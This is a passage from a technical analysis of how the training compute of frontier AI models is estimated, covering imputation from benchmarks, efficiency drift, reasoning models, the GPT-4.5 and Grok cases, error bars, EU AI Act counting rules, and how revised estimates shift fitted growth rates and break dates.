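Some estimates for closed models may also have been too high, since two imputed values are near the top of ranges that Epoch AI gave later. Imputation put GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while Epoch AI's later study of OpenAI's spending used a range of 1 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵, whose midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 2.2 × 10²⁵. Imputation put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 3.6 × 10²⁵, and Epoch AI later described 1 × 10²⁵ to 4 × 10²⁵ as likely.

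### Drift

Because training methods keep improving, a fixed reference set goes out of date. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, a model released t years after the reference models can reach the same score with 1/gᵗ as much compute. Imputation will therefore overestimate its compute by a factor of gᵗ.

Estimates of g vary widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10x per year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. Ho and colleagues estimate about 6x, but their results range from 1x to 50x depending on which Llama family they use to measure the effect of compute. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its 60x estimate by weighting the trends at different ability levels. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four estimates into a rate equivalent to 2.5x per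 year, although the main one concerns the compute needed to run models rather than train them.

The table converts these rates into errors. The last column shows how long drift alone takes to match the average error of 2.2 in Epoch AI's test.

| Source | Efficiency growth per year | Overestimate after 6 months | Overestimate after 1 year | Months to reach 2.2x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5x | 1.6x | 2.5x | 10 |
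| Ho and colleagues | 6x | 2.4x | 6x | 5 |
| Epoch AI | 10x | 3.2x | 10x | 4 |
| MIRI | 60x | 7.7x | 60x | 2 |

The rates toward the bottom are probably too high for this purpose. Epoch AI's 10x includes gains from reasoning models, whose compute Epoch AI doesn't impute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found 2x to 6x per year. At 3x to 6x, an estimate would be 1.7 to 2.4 times too high after six months, which is comparable to the method's ordinary error. After a year, the error from drift would be larger than the ordinary error.

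Epoch AI decided against imputing training compute for Gemini 2.0 Pro, a Google model from February 2025, because it came out later than other imputed models and the estimate would probably be too high. It did impute a value for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released the same month.

For older models, the error may be in the opposite direction. GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus all came out before Llama 3. If they were less efficient than the Llama 3 models, the method underestimated their compute. An analyst who uses one reference set for several years of releases could underestimate compute for the earliest models and overestimate it for the latest, which would make compute appear to grow faster than it did.

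Dividing each estimate by gᵗ would correct for drift if g were known. But Epoch AI's 80% interval for g is 2 to 50, so correcting for a one-year gap would add more uncertainty than the original estimate had.

The correction may also depend on a model's size. Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggest that some improvements save a much larger share of compute in big training runs than in small ones. Most of the measured gains came from the switch to the transformer, the design that nearly all language models now use. All the models in Epoch AI's test already used it, so the switch can't explain much of the drift between them, and better data is a more likely cause.

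Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, can produce a much bigger error. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance but took only 3% as much compute to train. Imputation would give it nearly the same compute as its teacher, roughly thirty times too much. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training did not involve a larger or more expensive model, which rules out this error for that model. Outsiders rarely have such a statement about other closed models.

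### Reasoning models

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI doesn't infer their training compute from benchmark scores because the curves come from ordinary models, and training compute may relate to scores differently in reasoning models.

Until 2024, most developers spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training, the main stage of training, as on post-training. Epoch AI estimates that new post-training techniques for reasoning let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its illustration, a model that costs $20 million to pre-train could match one that costs $200 million to pre-train, with $2 million spent on post-training for each. The cheaper model costs about a ninth as much in total, but an analyst using the old curves to infer compute from benchmark scores would get the same estimate for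 both.

Choosing which score to use is also a problem, because a reasoning model's score rises as it generates more text. The same model, with the same training compute, can therefore have many different scores. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting results over a range of compute budgets for this reason. A single curve of score against training compute doesn't account for how much text the model generates.

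Epoch AI therefore lists o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro only as probably having taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. This severely limits the method's usefulness for recent models. When Ho and colleagues checked how well a trend from September 2024 predicted the following year, every model that had since advanced the frontier of ability was a reasoning model.

### GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5 is not a reasoning model, so Epoch AI could impute its compute, and got 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But Epoch AI's study of OpenAI's spending suggests a much larger number. There, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days (10th to 90th percentiles), based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Goodyear, Arizona.

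With 35% utilisation and the H100's 16-bit peak of 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s, the low values give:

40,000 × (90 × 86,400) × 989 × 10¹² × 0.35 = 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The high values give:

100,000 × (165 × 86,400) × 989 × 10¹² × 0.35 = 4.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The middle of this range on a logarithmic scale is 2.3 × 10²⁶, or 3.6 times the imputed value. The two estimates could agree only if nearly every input to the hardware estimate were too high. Even with 40,000 chips and 90 days, utilisation would have to be 21% for them to match.

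That isn't impossible. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, saying that no single cluster had enough compute and the company "had to go to multicluster training". Spreading a run across clusters can reduce utilisation. But it also means OpenAI may have used chips outside the Arizona site, which would raise the total.

OpenAI's hints favor the larger estimate. When it released GPT-4.5, it said that new capabilities come "with every new order of magnitude of compute". In *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*, DeepLearning.AI took this to mean GPT-4.5 may have used ten times as much compute as earlier models. Ten times the estimate for GPT-4 would be 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to the middle of the hardware range.

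If the hardware range is right, imputation underestimated GPT-4.5's training compute, even though drift should have made the estimate too high. The most likely explanation is that the benchmarks had become too easy to separate the largest models. Ho and colleagues note that scores contain little information where a sigmoid is flat. GPT-4.5 was also bigger than any model in Epoch AI's leave-one-out test, so analysts had to extend the curve beyond the data they could check. In that test, imputation also shrank a sixfold difference between two Llama models to a factor of 2.3.

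Ho and colleagues' own scale offers a rough way to check this. It combines results from 38 benchmarks of varying difficulty, so the easy ones matter less at the top. GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 on it and GPT-4o scores 1.77. They model ability as rising by 0.168 each time the natural logarithm of compute rises by one, so if the two models were equally efficient, the ratio of their compute would be:

e^((2.09 − 1.77) / 0.168) = 6.7

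In Epoch AI's imputed estimates, GPT-4.5 used only 1.7 times as much compute as GPT-4o. Multiplying GPT-4o's imputed 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP by 6.7 instead gives 2.5 × 10²⁶, well within the hardware range, and using the lower GPT-4o figure of 2.2 × 10²⁵ gives 1.5 × 10²⁶. These results aren't independent measurements, because GPT-4o's compute is uncertain and the 0.168 comes from a few Llama models. But they show that a scale with harder benchmarks can remove most of the conflict.

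GPT-4.5 may also have been less efficient than the reference models. Epoch AI's cost illustration assumes that only about 1% of GPT-4.5's training budget went to post-training, which was becoming a cheap way to improve scores. The Llama 3 cutoff assumes that an undisclosed model is at least as efficient as Llama 3, so the method will usually underestimate the compute of a less efficient model. Drift is only an average tendency, so a 3.6-fold error in the other direction is unremarkable given the 41-fold spread that Mertens and colleagues found between models.

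Mertens and colleagues used another figure for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, based on guesses from the website LifeArchitect.ai. This is about 60 times the imputed value and almost certainly too high. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running constantly at its 16-bit peak for 165 days would perform only 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations.

The choice of compute estimate changes conclusions about GPT-4.5, which Mertens and colleagues found relatively inefficient for an OpenAI model. If its training compute were 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP instead of 4 × 10²⁷, and the rest of their regression stayed the same, its expected score would fall enough to remove about three-quarters of the negative model effect in their comparison with Llama 2. They acknowledge that outside guesses of compute are very uncertain, but when they repeated the study without them, compute was still the main reason for improvement among the best models.

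### Circularity

Imputed compute can't be used to study how scores depend on compute, because it was calculated by assuming a relationship between the two. Suppose someone fits a curve to the scores and compute of ten models, then uses it to impute compute for ten more. The new models will lie on or close to the curve, so a chart of all twenty will seem to show a stronger relationship than the original ten did. Epoch AI advises researchers to exclude imputed values from such studies, and its database has a field for the estimation method so that they can identify those values.

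The same problem affects estimates of efficiency growth. Imputation assumes that a closed model is about as efficient as the reference models. Researchers who use the imputed compute to measure efficiency gains will therefore find little or no progress, however much the developer has improved its methods. MIRI's study combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with benchmark scores, so any imputed values in its sample would bias the result toward less progress.

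Removing the imputed values leaves researchers with less data about closed models, the models for which they most need to measure drift. Epoch AI names unknown training compute as one of the main reasons estimates of efficiency growth are so uncertain. To correct an imputed value for drift, an analyst needs to know how fast efficiency is growing, but measuring that growth requires the compute figures that developers are withholding.

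Charts of compute over time can also mislead, though they are less obviously circular. If many recent points are imputed, part of the chart shows benchmark scores converted into FLOP, so rapid improvement in scores can look like rapid growth in compute. This could affect published trends such as those in Epoch AI's study of Chinese models, for which Epoch imputed 11 values.

Checking these estimates requires evidence that doesn't depend on benchmarks. One option is to test how much well-known text a model has memorized, since larger models tend to memorize more. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) found that this method gave reliable lower bounds on the parameter counts of open-weight models, then used it to estimate minimum counts for closed ones. A parameter count alone doesn't give training compute, but a high enough minimum could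 show that an imputed compute value is implausibly low.

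## How wide are the error bars, and do the errors move together?

Epoch AI gives each model in its database a confidence grade that corresponds to a range of possible error, from a factor of three either way for the best-documented models to a factor of 31 for the least documented. Each grade applies to a single model, but estimates for closed models often depend on one another, so one mistake can affect several estimates. Analysts also disagree about what to count, especially when much of a model's training is reinforcement learning.

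### Confidence grades

Epoch AI grades a compute estimate "Confident" if the developer reported the compute or everything needed to calculate it. Guessing the utilisation doesn't lower the grade, because the usual range of 30% to 50% is fairly narrow. Further ambiguity, such as an unknown number format, can lower the grade to "Likely". An estimate is "Speculative" if it comes almost entirely from plausible ranges for unreported inputs, such as the hardware and the training time.

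Each grade stands for a 90% confidence interval, a definition that Epoch AI's *Changelog* dates to June 2024. Simulating the errors requires a standard deviation. If the errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, a 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations to each side. A factor of ten is one order of magnitude, so an interval that extends that far each way has a standard deviation of 1 / 1.645 = 0.61 orders of magnitude. The last column of the table converts each standard deviation into months of growth at 5x per year.

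| Grade | 90% interval | Standard deviation (orders of magnitude) | Months of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3x either way | 0.30 | 5 |
| Likely | 10x either way | 0.61 | 10 |
| Speculative | 31x either way | 0.91 | 16 |

Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as its example of a Speculative estimate. Taken literally, that grade would put GPT-4's training compute anywhere from 6.8 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or from about twice GPT-3's compute to more than Grok 4's. The top of that range is impossible if the leaked hardware details are even roughly right, since 25,000 A100s running at peak speed for 100 days could perform only 6.7 × 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI's specific interval for GPT-4, from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.22, which is a quarter of the Speculative value and smaller than even the Confident one.

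The labels also vary between Epoch AI's publications. In a mid-2025 list of 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI calls the GPT-4 estimate "Low-precision", the middle of three labels, none of which comes with an interval. It calls the Grok 3 estimate "High-precision", although that estimate relies partly on public statements by xAI and its chief executive, Elon Musk.

A grade can also overstate the error in compute, because Epoch AI bases it on the least certain of three values: training compute, parameter count and dataset size. Compute is usually the least certain, but a model with well-documented compute and a guessed dataset size would get a low grade.

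Where researchers can measure the errors, they are mostly smaller than the lower grades suggest. Erben and colleagues compared hardware-based estimates with operation counts for 23 models and found an average difference of 1.4x, or 0.15 orders of magnitude, but both methods require a lot of public detail about a model. The seven errors in Epoch AI's test of benchmark imputation had a standard deviation of about 0.36 orders of magnitude, but that test used only open-weight models. For a leading closed model, a standard deviation between 0.2 and 0.6 seems more realistic than 0.91, though nobody can confirm this without the true figures.

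### Shared errors

Inflection-2.5 is the simplest case of one estimate depending on another, because Epoch AI first calculated its compute as 40% of GPT-4's. That calculation would give 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP if GPT-4's true compute were at the top of its interval, and 3.3 × 10²⁴ if it were at the bottom. Epoch AI's final figure of 1.0 × 10²⁵, which matches the older Inflection-2, depends only partly on GPT-4's. Lowering the estimate for GPT-4 would no longer change the one for Inflection-2.5, but raising GPT-4's above 2.5 × 10²⁵ would still raise it.

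The estimates for Anthropic's models also use GPT-4 as a reference point. Epoch AI imputed 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Claude 3 Opus from benchmark scores, and supports this by noting that the model's compute is known to be similar to GPT-4's, which helps only if the GPT-4 estimate is right. Epoch AI also considers Claude 3.5 Sonnet similar to GPT-4, and thinks Claude Sonnet 4 may be a scaled-up version of it. Claude Opus 4 is larger again, so Epoch AI places it between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An error in the GPT-4 estimate could therefore affect the estimates for all of these models.

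Imputed estimates share a different source of error, the set of reference models. Seven of the compute figures on the list are imputed from benchmark scores, and two more combine imputation with other evidence. If closed developers get more out of their compute than the developers of the reference models do, all of these estimates will tend to be too high. At least 12 of the 25 numerical estimates on the list depend partly on the reference set or on a figure for another model.

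Averaging many estimates doesn't remove an error they share. Suppose each estimate's error has two parts, a shared part with standard deviation s and an individual part with standard deviation u. The individual parts tend to cancel as the number of models, n, increases, but the shared part stays the same:

standard deviation of the average error = √(s² + u²/n)

The estimates for the seven imputed models each have a standard deviation of 0.36. If their errors were independent, their average would have a standard deviation of 0.14 and a 90% interval of 1.7x either way. If half of the variance were shared, s and u would both be about 0.25, and the average would have a standard deviation of 0.27 and a 90% interval of 2.8x either way. Adding hundreds more imputed models would only narrow that interval to 2.6x. The one-half share is an assumption, because measuring it would require knowing the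 closed models' true compute.

For the same reason, combining two methods helps only if their errors have separate sources. Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both a hardware-based estimate and an operation count, and that regulators use the geometric mean of the two, which is the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. An outsider who did this for GPT-4 would gain little, because both estimates come from the same leak.

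An error shared by all the imputed estimates distorts comparisons among them less than comparisons with models estimated by other methods. If every imputed estimate is twice the true value, the ratio of GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o is still correct. But Epoch AI's figure for Grok 3 is 12 times its imputed figure for GPT-4o, and if the imputed figure is twice the true one, the real ratio is 24. The seven imputed models all came out between November 2023 and February 2025, so a change to the reference set would move a block of neighboring points on a trend chart.

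### Grok 3 and Grok 4

The estimates for xAI's models depend heavily on a few public remarks. According to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*, Musk wrote that pretraining Grok 3 had taken ten times as much compute as Grok 2. The outlet inferred from the timing that xAI had used its Colossus cluster, with about 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 2 is 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so Musk's ratio would give 3.0 × 10²⁶ for Grok 3. With 90 days and 40% utilisation, both of which are assumptions, the hardware formula gives almost the same result:

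100,000 × (90 × 86,400) × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 = 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Epoch AI's figure for Grok 3 is about 50% higher, at 4.6 × 10²⁶. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 chips would need about 135 days to reach it.

Epoch AI puts Grok 4, the largest training run it knows of, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In a separate analysis of the electricity, money and water used to train the model, Epoch AI estimates that training took 246 million H100-hours. It based that estimate on details of Grok 3's training and assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up. It warns that xAI's public statements are "often vague" and that the uncertainty is significant.

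The analysis includes two estimates of the cost, one from rental prices and one from the chips' loss of value plus electricity. Both come to $490 million, but because both start from the same 246 million hours, their agreement is evidence about prices and not about the hours. If xAI used half as many hours, the figures for cost, electricity, water and emissions would all be twice the true values.

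The hours and the FLOP figure are hard to reconcile. At the H100's 16-bit peak, 246 million hours would allow:

246 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 989 × 10¹² = 8.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Performing 5 × 10²⁶ operations in that time would take 57% utilisation, which is above the typical range. xAI may have used 8-bit numbers for some of the training. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's 8-bit peak as 1,979 × 10¹² FLOP/s, and at that speed the implied utilisation is 29%. The FLOP estimate could also be too high, or the hours too low.

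Reinforcement learning makes 57% even less likely. In *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, Palazzolo reported xAI's statement that it had used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. If the two models had the same pretraining compute, the difference between their totals is nine times Grok 3's reinforcement learning compute. With totals of 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations for Grok 3 and 5.0 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, reinforcement learning would be about 9% of Grok 4's total. If Grok 4's total were 8% higher, at 5.4 × 10²⁶, the share would be 16%. Because such a small change in one uncertain estimate nearly doubles the share, these figures can't establish how much of Grok 4's training was reinforcement learning.

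### Why equal chip time is not equal compute

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a scoring system rates the attempts, and training makes the successful behavior more likely. Generating the attempts takes much of the computation. The model generates text one token at a time, and the chips must read its weights from memory for each step. In pretraining, the chips process whole passages at once, so they spend less time waiting for memory.

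In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) studied two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and assumed 15% to 35% utilisation for pretraining and 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning. Their appendix uses a lower range for reinforcement learning, 1% to 10%. These values are all for the H800, a version of the H100 with slower memory and slower connections between chips, so utilisation on H100s should be higher. The ratio between the two kinds of training matters more here than the exact levels.

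On a logarithmic scale, the middle of the utilisation range is 23% for pretraining and 10% for reinforcement learning, or 3% for reinforcement learning with the appendix's values. If a developer divides its chip time equally between the two, reinforcement learning accounts for about 30% of the operations, or 12% with the appendix's values. An analyst who knew the total chip-hours and applied the pretraining utilisation to all of them would overestimate training compute by a factor of 1.4, or 1.8 with the appendix's values.

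The same reasoning applies to Grok 4. If half of the 246 million hours went to reinforcement learning, and both pretraining and reinforcement learning used 16-bit arithmetic, Denain and Wu's main ranges would give a total of 0.9 to 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even 50% utilisation in pretraining and 20% in reinforcement learning would give only 3.1 × 10²⁶. These totals are well below Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10²⁶, although 8-bit arithmetic could close much of the gap.

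Denain and Wu also treat utilisation as a shared error. In each of their 50,000 simulations, they drew one utilisation value and one chip price for all the models, because they reasoned that both depend mostly on the market and the period. Drawing separate values for each model would have let the errors partly cancel and made the combined total look more certain.

The usual formula for counting operations underestimates the compute used in reinforcement learning, because it covers only the tokens that the model learns from. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, whether or not the developer later trains on it. The most extreme case that Erben and colleagues discuss is AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP and training on it took about 10¹¹, so counting only the training updates would miss 99.8% of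 the compute.

Epoch AI's database lets analysts calculate training compute from either chip-hours or training updates. For ordinary pretraining, the two methods give similar totals. For a model like AlphaGo Zero, they would differ by a factor of about 500, because only the chip-hours include the time spent generating self-play games.

### Synthetic data, reused models and 8-bit arithmetic

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines for the AI Act contain the most detailed public rules for counting training compute. Developers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. They can leave out safety tests and other evaluations, failed experiments, and the training of auxiliary models, such as one that scores answers during reinforcement learning. The guidelines aren't legally binding, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, but the Commission will base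 its enforcement on them.

Synthetic data, meaning training data that another model produced, can greatly increase the compute counted under these rules. If the data is not public, the developer must count the compute used to generate it, including any samples it threw away. For example, training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If a 405-billion-parameter model wrote one trillion of those tokens, at two operations per parameter per token, generating them adds 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP, or 13%. If the developer kept only one in ten generated tokens, generation took 8.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the total rises to 1.4 × 10²⁵. This puts the model above the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, even though its own training run is the same in both cases.

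Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to generate most synthetic data, because developers can reuse the data to train other models, much like text written by people. They would count that compute only when the data depends on the current state of the model being trained, as AlphaGo Zero's games did. Both sets of rules exclude the compute used to train a larger model whose outputs a smaller one learns from.

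Reused models cause even larger differences. Erben and colleagues describe a mixture-of-experts model assembled from ten existing models, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP. They recommend counting only the largest component's compute, which gives 10²⁵ FLOP, whereas the Commission counts the training of all the combined weights, which gives 10²⁶.

More commonly, a new release is built on an old one. xAI made Grok 4.6 by further post-training Grok 4.5, according to its *Public summary of training content for Grok 4.5 update for Grok 4.6*. Because Epoch AI's totals include the base model's compute, any error in the figure for Grok 4.5 would carry over to Grok 4.6. If an analyst plotted both, most of the compute behind the two points would come from the same run. Epoch AI avoids this in its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP by not counting later versions of the same base model separately.

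The Commission, like Epoch AI, counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, so a developer can nearly double its training compute by switching to 8-bit operations on the same chips. Some of the growth in a trend chart may therefore come from less precise arithmetic. Lee avoids this by using 16-bit speeds throughout a comparison of newer data centers with GPT-4's training run.

The Commission's rules could eventually produce much better figures, but outsiders won't necessarily see them. Developers must keep records of their computational resources and give them to the EU's AI Office on request. The summaries they must publish are far less specific. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) lists the amount of text only as "more than 10 trillion tokens", the highest of three options on the form. Without an upper limit or a parameter count, nobody can calculate the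 model's compute from that.

### When the counting changes over time

A disagreement over definitions matters little to a growth rate if it affects every model equally. Doubling the compute counted for every model raises the trend line by 0.3 orders of magnitude and leaves its slope unchanged. But most of the disputed items were small until recently. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Llama 3.1-405B took about 1% as much compute as pretraining it. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released about six months later, they estimate that post-training was roughly 20% of the total. The choice of what to count therefore affects newer models more, so it introduces a time-linked error, meaning one that changes with release date.

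Suppose pretraining compute grows 4x per year for two years, while post-training rises from 1% to 50% of total training compute. Even with perfect data and consistent rules, someone who counts only pretraining will find growth of 4x per year, while someone who counts everything will find 5.6x.

Mistakes in the estimates can be time-linked too, and they don't all point the same way.

| Practice | Older language models | Recent models |
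|---|---|---|
| Applying pretraining utilisation to all chip time | Little error | 1.4 to 1.8 times too high if reinforcement learning took half the time |
| Using a 16-bit peak for an 8-bit run | No error for models trained on A100s | Up to 2 times too low |
| Counting only training updates | Little error | Too low, because it omits text generated in reinforcement learning |
| Omitting private synthetic data, where the definition includes it | Usually little error | 2.3 times too low in the example above |

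These errors could offset one another, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel exactly or in every year. If analysts miss a new practice, their estimates will show a false jump if developers adopt it at about the same time, or a false change of slope if it spreads gradually.

The Commission's guidelines define training compute differently for different models. For general-purpose models outside the AI Act's systemic-risk category, they count only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. The broader rule, which includes compute used to generate private synthetic data, applies to models in that category and to deciding whether a model belongs there. A trend compiled from both kinds of figures would overstate growth, because it would use the narrow definition for many smaller, earlier models and the broad one for most of the largest recent ones.

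The best protection is to record each component of compute separately and apply one definition to every model. A March 2026 copy of Epoch AI's data on DataHub has columns for post-training compute, for compute used in distillation or synthetic data, and for lower and upper bounds on training compute. Missing data limits this approach, since Epoch AI's database lists fine-tuning compute for only 260 of its 3,731 models.

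## How does revising one estimate move a slope or a break date?

When an analyst revises the estimate of a model's training compute, the effect on the fitted growth rate depends on when the model came out. On a single trend line, the oldest and newest models have the most influence and those in the middle have almost none. If the line can bend, a model near the bend can change the growth rates on both sides of it, and modest errors can move the date of the bend by years.

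### One line through ten models

Analysts usually fit trend lines by least squares, which chooses the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. Let tᵢ be the release date of model i in years, t̄ the average release date, and yᵢ the base-10 logarithm of the model's compute. The slope of the line is:

b = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)yᵢ / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

Each yᵢ appears once, multiplied by the model's distance in time from the average date. Adding δ to the value for one model, yₖ, therefore changes the slope by:

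Δb = δ(tₖ − t̄) / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

Suppose ten models come out half a year apart and their compute grows by exactly 5x per year. The average date falls between the fifth and sixth models, the last model comes 2.25 years after it, and the squared distances add up to 20.625. Tripling an estimate adds 0.477 to its logarithm, so tripling the last one changes the slope by:

0.477 × 2.25 / 20.625 = 0.052

Tripling the last model's compute estimate raises the growth rate from 5x to about 5.6x per year, and tripling the first model's estimate lowers it to 4.4x. Tripling the sixth model's estimate raises it only to 5.07x, because that model is a quarter of a year from the average date.

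A single estimate matters much more in a short series. With five models half a year apart, tripling the last estimate raises the growth rate from 5x to 7.8x per year. This is a problem when looking for a recent trend break, because the newest segment may contain only a few models.

Errors at the ends of a series are also harder to notice, because the fitted line moves closer to the mistaken estimate. In the ten-model example, tripling the last estimate multiplies the line's value at that date by about 1.5, so the estimate ends up only about twice as high as the line. Tripling the sixth estimate leaves it 2.7 times as high as the line. An analyst checking for outliers would be more likely to spot the error in the sixth estimate, even though it barely affects the growth rate.

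### Letting the line bend

Suppose the analyst fits a line with a kink halfway through the same ten models, and true growth is still 5x per year throughout. If the sixth estimate is three times too high, the fitted growth rate is 6.3x per year before the kink and 4.1x after it, even though a single straight line would give 5.07x. If instead the last estimate is three times too high, growth appears to speed up from 4.5x to 7.0x.

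With otherwise perfect data, one such error in the sixth model's estimate doesn't give the kinked line a lower BIC than the straight one. But if the fifth and sixth estimates are both three times too high, the fitted growth rate falls from 7.8x to 3.2x, and the kinked line has the lower BIC. Neighboring estimates for closed models could easily share such an error.

### GPT-3, GPT-4 and Grok 3

Some charts include only models that used more compute than any before them. These series are short, so each estimate has a large effect on the slope or break date. For example, a series might contain just three models: GPT-3 (May 2020, 3 × 10²³ FLOP), GPT-4 (March 2023, 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP) and Grok 3 (February 2025, 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP). The gaps between them are about 2.8 and 1.9 years.

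The table shows what happens to the two growth rates when only the estimate for GPT-4 changes.

| GPT-4's training compute (FLOP) | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 7.0 × 10²⁴ (three times lower) | 3.1x per year | 8.7x per year |
| 8.2 × 10²⁴ (bottom of its 90% interval) | 3.3x | 8.1x |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ (current estimate) | 4.6x | 5.0x |
| 4.4 × 10²⁵ (top of its 90% interval) | 6.0x | 3.4x |
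| 6.3 × 10²⁵ (three times higher) | 6.8x | 2.8x |

With the current estimate of GPT-4's training compute, growth is nearly constant, with no sign of a break. Growth accelerates sharply after GPT-4 with the lower values and slows sharply with the higher ones. The estimate has this much influence because GPT-4 ends one line and starts the other, so raising it makes the first line steeper and the second shallower.

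An error in Grok 3's estimate would change only the later growth rate. That rate falls from 5.0x to 4.0x if Grok 3 used 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as Elon Musk's comparison with Grok 2 implies. If the estimates for GPT-4 and Grok 3 were both three times too high, later growth would still be 5.0x, but growth before GPT-4 would fall to 3.1x.

This example is an illustration, not a statistical fit, because two lines can always pass exactly through three points, leaving no data to test them against. It also omits other record holders, including Google's PaLM and Gemini Ultra. Revising the GPT-4 estimate could also change which models belong in the series. If GPT-4 used 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it would exceed Epoch AI's estimate of 5.0 × 10²⁵ for Gemini Ultra, and Gemini Ultra would never have held the record.

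A slope fitted to five models can still be very uncertain. Epoch AI fitted a line to OpenAI's five flagship GPT models and estimated that training compute grew 10.9x per year, with a 90% interval from 4.0x to 62.6x. It called the trend "incredibly noisy" and preferred to use all of OpenAI's top models.

### From a shift in the line to a shift in the date

Suppose that compute follows the line a₁ + b₁t before a break and a₂ + b₂t after it. The break date is where the lines meet:

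t* = (a₂ − a₁) / (b₁ − b₂)

If every estimate after the break is wrong by the same factor, the later line moves up or down by some amount δ without changing slope. The meeting point then moves by:

Δt* = δ / (b₁ − b₂)

Suppose training compute grows 6.9x per year before a break and 4.2x per year after it. Both are Epoch AI figures for frontier models, although they come from separate fits to overlapping periods. On a log10 scale, the slopes are 0.839 and 0.623 per year, a difference of 0.216. Doubling all the later estimates raises the later line by 0.301, which moves the break 0.301 / 0.216 = 1.4 years later, because the steeper early line takes longer to reach the raised one. Tripling them would move the break 2.2 years later.

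Small breaks are much harder to date than large ones. If growth falls from 10x to 2.5x per year, doubling the later estimates moves the break by six months. If it falls from 5x to 4x, the same doubling moves the break by about three years.

Revising one estimate usually changes the later line's slope as well as its height, and the change in slope can have the larger effect. Suppose the later line is fitted to five models released at half-year intervals, starting six months after the break. The table shows how far the point where the two lines meet moves when some of these models' estimates double and the earlier line stays the same.

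| Estimates doubled | Growth after the break | Change in break date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2x per year | None |
| All five | 4.2x | 1.4 years later |
| First only | 3.2x | 9 months later |
| Third only | 4.2x | 3 months later |
| Fifth only | 5.5x | 1.3 years earlier |

Doubling only the newest estimate moves the break earlier, whereas doubling all five moves it later. The later line becomes steeper, so it meets the earlier one further back. If the newest estimate tripled, later growth would be 6.5x, almost the same as the earlier 6.9x, and the lines would meet more than seven years too early, so the calculated date would mean very little.

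Statistical software uses the same division to find breaks. Muggeo (2008) describes *segmented*, a program that starts with a guess for the break date and fits a line on each side. It measures the gap between the lines at that date, divides the gap by the difference in slopes, and moves the date by the result. It repeats this until the gap is close to zero. The standard error of the final date is the standard error of the gap divided by the difference in slopes.

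In the earlier example of seven imputed models, the average error had a standard deviation of 0.14 orders of magnitude if the errors were independent, and 0.27 if half the variance was shared. If those seven models determined the height of the later line and both slopes were known, these errors would give the break date a standard deviation of about eight months in the independent case and 15 months in the shared one. Uncertainty about the slopes would increase both figures.

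### Random errors and errors linked to time

Random errors are as likely to be too high as too low, whatever a model's release date. They don't push the slope in either direction on average, but they make it less certain. If each estimate has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the slope has a standard deviation of:

σ / √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

For the ten models in the first example, an error of 0.3 orders of magnitude in each estimate gives a 90% interval of 3.9x to 6.4x per year around a true growth rate of 5x.

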